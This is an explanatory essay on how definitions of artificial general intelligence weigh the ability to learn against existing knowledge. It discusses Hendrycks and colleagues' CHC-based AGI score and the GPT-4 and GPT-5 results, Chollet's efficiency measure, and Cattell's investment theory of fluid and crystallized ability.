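# Weighting the ability to learn above existing knowledge and skill in definitions of AGI

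## How AGI scores are built, and how learning differs from what is already known

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do roughly the whole range of mental work a person can do, rather than only one task, such as playing chess or translating. Researchers have never agreed on a definition. Some proposals test a system on a list of abilities and add the results into a single score. Anyone who writes such a definition has to decide how much each ability counts, and this decision matters most for systems that are very good at some things and very bad at others.

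One AI system might answer exam questions in chemistry, economics and art history but forget by Tuesday whatever a user teaches it on Monday. Another might know only about as much as a schoolchild but be able to learn a subject in a week, from a textbook and some corrections from a teacher, and retain it. The first would win a quiz held today, but the second might win one held in a year. Which of them is closer to AGI depends on how much weight the definition gives to existing knowledge relative to the ability to learn.

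*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes this choice more explicit than any other definition. It takes its list of abilities from the study of human intelligence. Its 33 authors include the psychologist Kevin McGrew and AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio.

### The human abilities behind the list

Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory is a classification of human mental abilities, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It is based on factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. Carroll reanalysed 461 sets of test results for a book published in 1993 and grouped the abilities into three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as repeating a string of digits. The middle level contains ten to sixteen broad abilities, depending on the version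 of the theory, including reasoning, knowledge, short-term memory and processing speed. The top level is a single general factor, *g*, which represents the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on the others. Horn never accepted *g*, and some psychologists dispute other parts of the theory. Even so, nearly all major IQ tests now use the CHC approach, according to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025).

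The two broad abilities that matter most here are fluid reasoning (Gf) and crystallized knowledge (Gc). Fluid reasoning is solving new problems that learned habits or facts alone cannot solve. In its best-known test, Raven's Progressive Matrices, the test-taker sees a grid of abstract shapes with one cell empty, works out the rule by which the shapes change, and picks the shape that fits. Crystallized knowledge is knowledge and skill gained through education and experience. One sample item in the knowledge test of Hendrycks and colleagues is to name the Big Five personality traits, which someone who has never come across them could not work out by reasoning. In his investment theory, Cattell proposed that people build crystallized knowledge by applying fluid reasoning to learning over years.

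A right answer does not always show which ability produced it. In an example from Horn, a hospital has 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg and wear a shoe on it, and half of the rest are barefoot. How many shoes are in use? Someone who knows algebra can let *x* be the number of one-legged patients. They wear *x* shoes, and (100 − *x*)/2 of the others wear two each, so the total is *x* + (100 − *x*) = 100. A child who doesn't know algebra can reach 100 by noticing that the two-legged patients average one shoe each, as the one-legged patients do. The problem is worse with AI systems, because their training data may contain the test or something close to it, so Hendrycks and colleagues advise graders to reword questions or substitute similar ones.

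### The ten domains and the scores of two models

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. The standard is one such adult, not the combined expertise of all such adults. The definition leaves out physical skills and does not try to measure economic value. A system that passes every test scores 100%, which counts as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that this score describes someone who has mastered every area tested, which is a higher bar than having a college degree.

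*A Definition of AGI* turns CHC theory's broad abilities into ten domains and gives each one 10% of the total, to favour breadth. Each domain is split into smaller parts with their own pass marks. A system earns the full two points for science by getting the top grade in at least two of physics, chemistry and biology on Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for university credit. In the reasoning domain, Raven's matrices are worth four points, two for puzzles described in words and two for puzzles shown as pictures, and full marks require a result at or above the 90th percentile of people. The four points for not making things up require an error rate below 5% on a set of short factual questions, without web search. The test is a specification, not a fixed dataset, so different graders could arrive at somewhat different scores.

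The authors graded two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Decoding words, comprehension, composition, usage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematical ability | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
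| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, reading other minds, adapting to feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in active attention | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Taking in new information and keeping it | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent and accurate access to stored knowledge | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | 0% | 4% |
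| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Newer models have overtaken both GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), so these figures don't show what a current system would score, but the uneven gains between the two are still useful. GPT-5 scored thirty points higher than GPT-4, with the largest gains in reasoning (seven), mathematics (six) and hearing (six). None of the gain came from long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it after the session ends. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) attributes this to models of that generation being "frozen" after training, so that each new session started from the same point as the last. Khoja, who also co-wrote the definition, and Hiscott judged this the only gap that would take a research breakthrough to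 close, and not just ordinary engineering.

### What a weight does

Write *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ for a system's results in the ten domains, each from 0 to 100, and *w*₁ to *w*₁₀ for the weights, which add up to 1. The AGI score is then

*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*s*₁₀.

With every weight at 0.1, a rise of ten points in any domain adds one point to the total. A system that gains ten points in general knowledge and loses ten in memory storage therefore keeps the same score. If storage had twice the weight of knowledge, the system would need to gain twenty points in knowledge to make up for losing ten in storage. The weights determine how much of one ability makes up for a loss in another, and a score that allows such trade-offs is called compensatory.

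The two systems from the beginning show how the weights can change which one scores higher. Suppose the knowledgeable system gets 90 for general knowledge and 0 for storage, the fast learner gets 30 and 50, and they tie on everything else. With equal weights, the knowledgeable system leads by 90 to 80 on those two domains combined. If storage counts double, the fast learner leads by 130 to 90. The fast learner moves ahead once storage weighs more than 1.2 times as much as knowledge, a fairly small change from equal weights.

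Reweighting does not always have this large an effect. If storage had 30% of the total and the other nine domains shared the remaining 70% equally, GPT-5 would drop from 57% to about 44% and GPT-4 from 27% to 21%. Both would look further from AGI, but their order would stay the same because both score zero on storage. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that scores 90% overall with zero for storage, and say its "amnesia" would severely limit what it can do. Partly for this reason, they recommend publishing the ten domain scores along with the total. With storage at 30%, that system would still score 70%, so a heavy weight on storage does not prevent a system without it from scoring well.

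CHC theory supplies the list of abilities but doesn't specify how much each should count when judging a machine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a study of how people argue about AGI claims, lists the weights among several choices left to whoever applies the theory to AI. Others include how to add up the results and under what conditions to test memory.

### Which domains are about learning

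The argument over weights is mostly about two kinds of ability. A learning-enabling ability lets a system gain further abilities. A static competence is knowledge or skill that the system already has when someone tests it, whatever its source. On the definition's website, Hendrycks and colleagues instead group the ten domains under acquired knowledge, perception, central executive and output, with no heading for learning.

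Two domains belong fairly clearly on the learning side. Long-term memory storage does almost by definition. On-the-spot reasoning, the definition's version of fluid reasoning, does because working out a rule from a few examples is a way of gaining something new from experience. The part of this domain closest to learning is a card-sorting test, in which the test-taker sorts cards by a hidden rule, hears only "right" or "wrong" after each card, and has to notice when the rule changes without warning. GPT-5 did not earn the one point out of a hundred that this test is worth.

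General knowledge and mathematics are the clearest examples of static competence, though according to the paper, advanced mathematics also takes reasoning. Vision, hearing and speed also belong in this group, but less clearly. A system either can or cannot transcribe a talk on the day of the test, but it would also use sight and hearing to take in new material.

That leaves three domains which do not sort well.

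Working memory is the ability to hold information in active attention and change it. People need it to learn from a lecture, but it doesn't store what they learn. In a language model (a system trained to predict text), the nearest equivalent is the context window, the stretch of text the model can take into account at once. Developers often make that window very long and fill it with old conversations or whole codebases to compensate for the model's lack of long-term storage. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and expect it to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

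Retrieval tests partly measure existing knowledge. A system needs that knowledge to list uses for a pencil in a minute, or to decline to describe a campaign that Napoleon never fought. But learning also depends on retrieval, because a newly stored fact is useless if the system cannot find it again.

People learn to read at school, and from then on reading is an existing skill, but they also use it to learn much of what else they know. One sample item gives the system a product manual and asks how long the battery warranty lasts. A model can answer correctly by using its existing reading skill to find a new fact, yet remember nothing from the manual the next day. GPT-5 scored 10 out of 10 for reading and writing and 0 for memory storage.

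Sorted this way, the equal weights look like this:

| Group | Domains | Share of the AGI score | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-enabling | Reasoning, storage | 20% | 0% | 7% |
| Static | General knowledge, mathematics, vision, hearing, speed | 50% | 15% | 32% |
| Some of both | Reading and writing, working memory, retrieval | 30% | 12% | 18% |

So ten equal weights give learning somewhere between a fifth and a half of the total, depending on where the last three domains go.

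*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) sorts the domains differently. Its mathematical model of how reliance on AI might change human thinking needs only two categories, fluid and crystallized. Reasoning, working memory and speed count as fluid. Knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and both long-term memory domains count as crystallized, and vision and hearing count as neither. This groups storage with knowledge, the opposite of where the table above puts it. The two classifications disagree less than they seem to. Memory resembles crystallized ability because its contents are knowledge, but the storage test measures how well a system takes in new material, and a system with very little general knowledge could pass most of it.

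Whether memory is classed as crystallized or fluid affects the score. Jolakoski and colleagues computed the ratio of GPT-5's combined score to a human baseline and got 0.54 with both memory domains classed as crystallized, 0.66 with both classed as fluid, and 0.72 without them. Moving vision and hearing into either group changed the ratio by less than 0.03. Anyone designing a weighting scheme that favours "learning" therefore has to decide first how to treat memory.

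### Storing a fact, learning a skill, and reasoning without keeping anything

Everyday talk of learning covers at least three different things, and the definition's own test items are enough to tell them apart.

In one test, a grader introduces the system to several made-up people, each with a name, a job and a hobby. After 48 hours' worth of other experiences, the grader asks in a new session who the botanist was, which tests whether the system stored a fact. In another test, the grader teaches the system an arbitrary cipher and gives the cipher a name. After two days' worth of experiences, the system has to encrypt a message given only the cipher's name. This is closer to learning a skill, since the system has to carry out a procedure and not merely describe it. A Raven's matrix tests reasoning but not learning, since a system could solve a hundred of them without retaining anything from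 one to the next.

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) notes that, in people, learning procedures is separable from learning facts. It also distinguishes learning, which is acquiring new knowledge, from memory, which is retaining it. A system that can recall old facts but cannot update them has failed at learning, while one that took in a fact and later lost it has failed at memory. The paper notes that the two may be hard to separate in practice, and that many current systems learn only during training or in context.

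In-context learning is a language model's use of examples or information in its current input, without any change to its parameters (the numbers set during training). If the grader had asked for the encrypted message one minute after explaining the cipher, in the same session, in-context learning would have been enough to answer. The definition's storage tests rule this out by requiring a new session. They also forbid external tools, but it is unclear how this applies to a system with a built-in notebook, because a file of notes outside the model can carry over between sessions without changing the model.

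Continual learning means gaining knowledge and skill from experience during use, and building on them without losing what was known before. Keeping notes alone does not achieve this. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) divides stored material into records of what happened, facts, and procedures for how to act. The same line of text can be a fact or a procedure, depending on whether the system uses it as information or as an instruction. After storing a note, the system has to find it again, use it, and do better as a result, and any of these steps can fail. A system that learns by changing its parameters also risks damaging abilities it had before.

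Hendrycks and colleagues describe their storage domain as the capability to "continually learn new information", but eight of its ten points are for recalling names and faces, stories, films, past conversations, phone numbers, word lists and diagrams. One is for sticking to a user's stated preferences, and one is for procedures such as the cipher. None is for getting better at a task with practice, or for still being able to do old tasks after learning new ones. A system that remembered every conversation perfectly could score at least eight of the ten without improving at anything.

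## The view that general intelligence is the ability to learn

The AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues gives learning the same weight as mathematics or hearing, and anyone who thinks learning matters more can raise its weight. Some researchers object that learning is what the word "general" means, so it should not be one item on a list, whatever its weight. People can do many things because they learned to do them, and they can still learn things that nobody has thought to list. On this view, what a system knows when it is tested only reflects past learning, by the system or by whoever built it.

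### Learning in the first definitions of AGI

This idea is as old as the term "artificial general intelligence". Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 for AI that could "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", as *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recounts, but few people noticed. In 2001 or 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper, as Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*.

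The book's definition, which made the term popular, described AGI as AI systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve many kinds of complex problems. The systems also had to be able "to learn to solve new problems that they didn't know about" when they were created.

In his chapter *Essentials of general intelligence*, Peter Voss (2002) defined general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything", at least in principle. A generally intelligent system is distinguished by its ability to acquire and improve knowledge and skills and apply them well, rather than by how much it already knows or can do. He argued that a system that can learn will eventually acquire any specialised skill it lacks, but a collection of specialised skills will never develop the ability to learn. If AGI is possible, he thought, much of the effort put into huge hand-built databases of facts would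 turn out to be wasted, because a learning system could gather the facts itself and keep them up to date.

Voss admitted that designing a system for this kind of generality makes it worse at particular tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would not have won if its designers had also wanted it to learn languages, direct air traffic and diagnose patients.

### Why skill alone proves little

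Voss gave no way to quantify the ability to learn. The best-known attempt to do so is *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet.

His argument starts from the way people judge each other. Someone who plays chess well had to learn it with the same mind they use for everything else, so their chess is fair evidence of wider ability. The inference fails for a machine because its developer can supply the skill directly, either by building in knowledge, such as good opening moves, or by providing unlimited training data until the system has met nearly every situation that will come up. Either way, the system may play superbly, but an observer still can't tell how it would cope with something nobody had prepared it for.

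One of Chollet's examples is OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. It had trained on tens of thousands of years of simulated games, but it could play only a restricted version with 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its release to the public, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

### Chollet's formula

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. ARC Prize, which runs the puzzle tests based on his paper, simplifies this in *ARC-AGI Series* to how quickly you can learn new skills.

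The formula comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In simplified form, each task contributes

value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average of these contributions over all the tasks in some scope. (The full version also averages over the different courses of training that the system might receive.)

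The *scope* is the set of tasks in question. Chollet doesn't think any intelligence covers every possible task. A system might learn board games efficiently and be hopeless at languages, and a tester can't infer its ability in one scope from a result in the other. He is interested in the range of tasks that people can learn, and he calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense.

*Skill* is the level the system has to reach on a task, and a task on which it never reaches that level contributes nothing. Whoever applies the formula also picks a *value* for each task, a number that puts skill at different tasks on one scale.

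*Priors* are what the system has before training begins. If the untrained system already contains 30% of the information in the shortest program that can do the task at the required level, its priors for the task are 0.3.

*Experience* is the amount of information about the task that the system receives during training, measured on the same scale, not the number of hours or examples. Information that is irrelevant or that the system already knows adds nothing. If the system fails to learn something and has to be shown it again, that information counts again, so total experience can exceed 1.

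*Generalization difficulty* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the test goes beyond the training. Suppose a learner practises parking on ten streets. If the test is on the same ten streets, what they practised is enough to pass and the difficulty is 0. If it is in a foreign city where traffic keeps to the other side, the lessons lack most of what the learner needs and the difficulty is much closer to 1. Chollet also subtracts whatever the developer built in. If the developer foresaw the foreign city and programmed for it, the test is easier and the system gets less credit for passing.

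Suppose two systems learn an unfamiliar board game to the same standard. Both have priors of 0.2, a generalization difficulty of 0.5, and value and skill of 1. The fast learner needs experience of 0.3, while the slow learner needs 1.8 because it has to meet the same situations repeatedly. The fast learner's contribution is 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1, and the slow learner's is 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.25. They would be evenly matched in play, but on this measure the fast learner is four times as intelligent, at least for this game. A third system, whose developer programmed in the complete strategy, plays just as well without practice. It has nothing left to work out, so its generalization difficulty and its contribution are both 0.

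This goes much further than giving learning a heavier weight. In a weighted sum, a higher knowledge score always raises the total, however small its weight. Chollet's formula puts the knowledge a system starts with in the denominator, so more of it lowers the result unless it brings more tasks within reach. He therefore wants intelligence tests to leave out crystallized abilities.

A system that could already do every task in the scope would score zero, which is a strange result if "intelligence" has its everyday meaning. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker doubts that the broad everyday notion reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. The zero is easier to accept if it means only that the system's ability to learn is untested, because the tasks gave it nothing to learn.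 That is a reason to test it on other tasks, but not much of a reason to call it unintelligent.

Chollet's formula still requires weights. Because it includes a value term, anyone who uses it has to decide how much each task counts, for example chess relative to nursing. Hendrycks and colleagues had to make the same kind of decision about abilities.

### How much a learner starts with

The result also depends heavily on the priors, which are hard to measure because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a task. Chollet concedes that quantifying priors in full is impractical. He recommends that test designers state which priors a test assumes and compare only systems that share them. His own puzzles assume a short list of priors, as close as he could make it to what people are born with. The rule about shared priors is sensible for comparing two programs with the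 same starting point, but it helps less with comparing a person and a language model, as most definitions of AGI require.

Whether a person or a model is the more efficient learner can depend on the value given to the person's inborn priors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person learns a task with experience of 0.1, while a model needs experience of 0.6 and began with priors of 0.1. Everything else is equal. The model's priors and experience total 0.7. If the person's priors are 0.4, the person's total is 0.5, and the person is the more efficient learner. If they are 0.6, the two tie, and if they are 0.7, the model is more efficient. Nobody knows how to tell which value is right for a real person and a real task.

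Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, discussed this problem in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. A teenager learns to drive in only about ten hours, but starts with eyesight that evolution has been improving for hundreds of millions of years. Sutskever suspects that his own ability to recognise cars was already good enough for driving when he was five. He is willing to attribute much of human ability in vision, hearing and movement to evolution.

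Sutskever thinks mathematics and programming are better evidence, because they did not exist until recently. People are still good at learning them, far better in his view than the AI models of 2025, and he infers that people "might have just better machine learning, period". The inference is reasonable but incomplete. He has shown that people lack a special-purpose prior for programming, but they may still have useful priors, since programmers also use language, planning and a sense of number, and some of the groundwork for these may well be inherited.

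Chollet counts only the information that evolution left in the newborn, not how long evolution took. Sutskever believes that there is little of this information but that it is very useful.

With language models, the difficulty is how to treat pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Pretraining could be classed as the model's priors, since it comes before any particular task, or as experience. The formula adds the two together, so this choice matters less than whether pretraining is counted at all. If a tester counts only the examples in the prompt, a model may seem to learn a task from three examples when it was trained on thousands of similar ones. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) argues more generally that learning-based definitions tend not to specify whether learning from a prompt counts, and that a model with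 broad enough pretraining can meet them by only seeming to learn.

### Learning a task or doing it

Despite these problems, some researchers think that the ability to learn is easier to measure than existing knowledge and skill. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun, 2026) divides definitions of AGI into those about AI that can learn to do tasks and those about AI that can already do them. Definitions also differ, independently of this, in whether they cover all tasks, important tasks, tasks humans can do, or only important tasks humans can do. Legg, who suggested the name "AGI" for a book that made learning part of the definition, later helped to write a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which puts ability above adaptability.

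Goldfeder and colleagues favour defining general intelligence as the ability to learn partly because this is more practical to test. If a definition is based on what a system can do, testers have to check every task, and there are always more tasks. For example, OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and confirming this would require testing a system on an ever-growing set of benchmarks. Learning can instead be measured by how fast a system picks up a task that is new to it.

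This contrast is slightly oversimplified, because researchers can only time the learning of particular tasks, and someone has to pick those tasks from the same endless supply. If the tasks are poorly chosen, the test measures something much narrower than learning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* reports the criticism that Chollet's puzzles may measure an aptitude for one class of puzzle.

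The argument does support inferring more from a sample of tasks when the system has to learn them. If a system quickly learns twenty unrelated tasks that neither it nor its developers had seen before, there is some reason to expect that it could learn a twenty-first. Full marks on twenty tasks it had practised would be much weaker evidence about the next one. The tasks need to be unrelated. *Physical AI* (2026), a book on AI that acts in the physical world, points out that quick learning within one narrow family of tasks is poor evidence of breadth, just as a large repertoire that never grows is poor evidence that a system can adapt.

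It is also unclear how to measure the ability to learn. Goldfeder and colleagues mostly discuss time, whereas Chollet counts information. A program that reaches champion level by playing ten million simulated games overnight learns fast, but it may use experience very wastefully. Goldfeder and colleagues don't seem troubled by this, and mention self-play and large-scale simulation as ways for AI to overtake people without imitating them. They write that their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they reject his view that researchers should measure progress against human intelligence.

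### Why Goldfeder and colleagues would drop the term AGI

They would also give up the term AGI, mainly because they don't think human intelligence is general. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best chess player in history, but ordinary computer programs beat him easily. In their view, he seems good at chess only because other people are so bad at it. Evolution equipped people for a small range of tasks, and people don't notice the tasks outside that range. A definition based on human abilities, like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, therefore contradicts its own name because it isn't about generality. A definition that covers every possible task also fails, because no system with finite resources could be good at all of them. They add that the term has become so loose that some people believe AGI is already here, as Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2026.

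Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already objected to the claim that humans are not general. He argues that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough of these, so real people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides judge generality by what a mind can learn, but they disagree about whether to account for practical limits.

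Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can adapt to outdo people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks people can't. This is an odd goal for a paper that favors specialists. They say the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry, but a system that met their definition could learn to do both, and most people would call that general. Goertzel, who popularized the term AGI, grants that no real intelligence is totally general and that some are more general than others. If generality is a matter of degree, most of the contradiction goes away.

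They support their substantive point, which is about resources, with the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning method works best for every problem. The theorem is weaker support than it seems, because it treats all conceivable problems alike, including those with no pattern to find, while the tasks people care about have a good deal in common. AlphaFold is stronger support, because it made dramatic gains in predicting protein shapes as a result of being built and trained for that alone. This is evidence that concentrating on one task improves results, much as Voss said of Deep Blue, but it isn't evidence about how a definition should treat the ability to learn.

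They also leave "useful" undefined, though they mention economic value and social agreement as possible standards. So their proposal, like Chollet's, still needs someone to decide which tasks matter.

### A mind that can learn every job

Sutskever also has doubts about the term AGI, but for a different reason. He thinks it caught on as a reaction to "narrow AI", such as chess programs that could beat Garry Kasparov but do nothing else. People wanted an AI that could do everything. Pretraining then made models better at nearly everything at once, and the two ideas together led people to picture AGI as a finished product. He thinks this went too far, since by that standard "a human being is not an AGI". A person has a foundation of skills but lacks a huge amount of knowledge, and relies on continual learning to make up for it.

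Sutskever compared the superintelligence he has in mind to a brilliant and eager fifteen-year-old who doesn't know very much yet. It would go off to become a programmer or a doctor and learn the job by doing it. Sutskever agreed when Patel said this meant a mind that can *learn* to do every job in the economy, in contrast to OpenAI's definition, which describes a finished mind that already knows how to do every job.

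Sutskever argues for valuing the ability to learn over skill by comparing two imaginary students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Asked which would have the better career, Patel picked the second, and Sutskever said that the models of the time were like the first, but even more so. Like Chollet's formula, the example separates skill from the efficiency of acquiring it. Most people will probably share Patel's intuition, but it is only an intuition. When Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours, Sutskever could only answer that some people have "it", as a fellow student of his once did.

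### The learner's first day

A system that could learn anything but knew nothing would be useless at a job until it had learned how to do it. A hospital can't put a brilliant fifteen-year-old in charge of a ward, and it seems unreasonable for a definition of AGI to rank the teenager above a system that could run the ward today.

Nobody discussed here defends a learner that starts from nothing. Sutskever's fifteen-year-old can already talk, read and reason, though Sutskever expects it to go through a period of trial and error after release. Goldfeder and colleagues think that fast adaptation requires strong assumptions about the world, and that a system should acquire these assumptions by first absorbing generic knowledge from large amounts of unlabelled data. They see this knowledge as a means to learning. If they are right, a test of learning speed already rewards it indirectly, because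 a system without it would learn more slowly.

Patel also suggested that the first day would matter less if copies of one model took different jobs, learned them at the same time, and then pooled what they had learned, which people cannot do with their minds. The model would then go through a first day once for each job, not once for each copy. After enough jobs it could do nearly everything, and would pass a test of what it can already do as well as a test of learning.

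A definition based purely on learning gives a system no credit for the competence it already has. *Physical AI* observes that many unfamiliar situations call only for existing competence, and that new learning becomes necessary only when a system's knowledge and skills both fall short. For example, a doctor can treat a stranger's heart attack without learning any new medicine. Much of what people do at work depends on this kind of ability, which is a good reason to give a system credit for it.

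This matters more the longer the learning takes. If a system could learn nursing in an afternoon, hardly anyone would mind that it didn't already know how. But if it took three years, as it does for people, a hospital with patients waiting would choose a system that could already nurse.

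## The view that abilities which produce others should count for more

A definition can reward learning and still give a system credit for what it already knows. One way is to keep all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains but give more weight to those that help a system gain the others. Reasoning and long-term memory storage are the obvious candidates. Much of the argument that these two produce other abilities comes from investment theory, which grew out of a puzzle about brain injuries.

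### Hebb's patients and Cattell's coral

Between 1937 and 1939, the psychologist Donald Hebb tested patients in Montreal after a surgeon had removed parts of their brains to stop epileptic seizures. The operations often did not visibly lower IQ. One man's IQ rose from 83 to 94 after he lost both frontal lobes. Another man, who lost his right temporal lobe, scored well above average on language tests but below average on non-verbal ones. Hebb also found that brain damage around birth lowered both verbal and non-verbal abilities, while many people who suffered it as adults kept a good vocabulary but lost other abilities.

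Hebb's explanation was that acquiring an ability takes more intellectual power than keeping it. A child with brain damage struggles to build a vocabulary, but an adult with brain damage can go on using one they have already built. He called this power intelligence A and thought it peaked around the start of adolescence, then slowly declined. Intelligence B consisted of the lasting changes that intelligence A had produced in how a person sees things and approaches problems.

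In *Hebb and Cattell*, Brown (2016) used the two men's letters to work out how this became Cattell's theory. Hebb explained his ideas to Cattell the evening before presenting them at a psychology conference in September 1941. Less than three weeks later, Cattell sent him a draft that proposed two kinds of ability, "fluid" and "crystallized", as a new hypothesis. In it, he compared crystallized ability to dead coral, whose outline shows how far the living process once reached. Hebb replied that he liked the coral comparison, but that the hypothesis was his own in other words. When Cattell published the theory in 1943, he wrote that Hebb had independently stated two thirds of it. Brown thinks Hebb deserves more credit and would call it the Hebb–Cattell theory. Cattell's own additions included identifying fluid ability, in children, with the general factor *g*.

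Cattell did not return to the theory until 1963, when he analysed the results of 277 schoolchildren on traditional and "culture-fair" intelligence tests. He found two general factors, which he identified as crystallized and fluid ability. This supported the distinction between them, but a pattern in one set of test results can't show that one ability produced the other. In a 1971 book, he described how that might happen.

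### From reasoning to knowledge

Suppose a pupil meets fractions for the first time. Existing habits aren't enough, so the pupil has to use fluid reasoning to see how the numbers relate. With practice the method becomes routine and takes little reasoning. If the pupil remembers it, it becomes part of their crystallized knowledge, which they can use when the class moves on to algebra. According to investment theory, what someone knows at fifteen is the result of years of such episodes, which would explain why people who reason well also tend to know more.

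*Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* (Scherrer, Breit and Preckel, 2024) explains that Cattell thought knowledge depends on reasoning and also on the time a person spends learning, their interest and their memory, which he grouped together as the "common learning investment". Learners also need opportunities. A child who reasons brilliantly but has no teacher or books will probably not discover algebra. *Antecedents of Interest and the Investment of Fluid Intelligence* (Ganzach, 2021) quotes Cattell's summary, in which this year's crystallized ability depends on last year's fluid ability and interest in schoolwork and abstract problems.

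The knowledge a person gains depends on what they study. Until adolescence this is mostly the school curriculum, according to *Processes Underlying the Relation between Cognitive Ability and Curiosity with Academic Performance* (2022), and after that it varies with people's education, jobs and hobbies. Two people who reason equally well may become a lawyer and a mechanic, each knowing very little of what the other knows. A general knowledge test made up of school subjects, like the one in the AGI score, would miss most of what the mechanic had learned.

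Later psychologists revised the theory. Phillip Ackerman's version still holds that reasoning builds knowledge, but it gives a larger role to personality and to interests in particular kinds of work. Matthias Ziegler and colleagues proposed that people who are open to new experiences seek out more varied surroundings, which improves their reasoning, which then builds their knowledge. They also proposed that success with unfamiliar problems makes people more curious. In this version, reasoning is partly produced by other traits, and the process starts with a personality trait that isn't among the ten domains. Anyone who wants to give extra weight to whatever produces other abilities would have to decide how far back in this sequence to go.

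### Whether reasoning and effort add or multiply

Cattell left open how the inputs combine. They might have separate effects that add up, or each might depend on the other. With "effort" standing for time and interest, and both inputs on a scale from 0 to 10, a simple additive version would be

growth in knowledge = reasoning + effort

and a simple multiplying version would be

growth in knowledge = (reasoning × effort) ÷ 5.

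A pupil with 10 for both reasoning and effort gains 20 whether the inputs add or multiply. A pupil with 5 for both gains 10 if they add and 5 if they multiply. The difference is largest for a pupil with 10 for reasoning and 0 for effort, who gains 10 if they add and nothing if they multiply.

Ganzach reads Cattell's original theory as multiplying the inputs, since reasoning that isn't invested in learning should produce nothing, but notes that most later models, including Ackerman's, add them. Brandt and Lechner (2022), in *Fluid Intelligence and Competence Development in Secondary Schooling*, explain that if the inputs multiply, reasoning and diligence are each necessary for learning but neither is sufficient. They also describe a compensatory possibility, in which either one is enough and hard work can make up for weak reasoning, but find it less plausible. Studies of pupils have given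 mixed results.

Whether the inputs add or multiply affects how well weights can represent them. If they add, an extra point of reasoning helps every learner equally, which a fixed weight can represent, but if they multiply, the value of that point depends on the learner's other inputs. The same applies if memory storage replaces effort. A system that reasons superbly but stores nothing would accumulate nothing, and one that stores everything but can't reason would accumulate little more than a transcript. A weighted sum would still give the first system full credit for its reasoning, whatever the weights. The multiplying version therefore gives a strong reason to care about both abilities, but a larger weight on each expresses this only roughly.

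### The argument in premises

The argument for extra weight needs more than investment theory. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. Fluid reasoning and long-term memory storage produce other abilities, such as general knowledge and mathematics. (Empirical.)
2. The other abilities do much less to produce reasoning and storage, or to produce one another. (Empirical.)
3. Both of these things are true of AI systems as well as people. (Empirical.)
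4. A definition of AGI should reflect what a system could come to do, and not only what it can do on the day of the test. (About what a definition is for.)
5. The scores in the other domains don't already give reasoning and storage enough credit for what they produce. (Partly empirical, but what counts as "enough" depends on what the definition is for.)
6. A larger weight is a good way to give them the missing credit. (About what a definition is for.)

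Therefore, reasoning and storage should count for more than the other domains.

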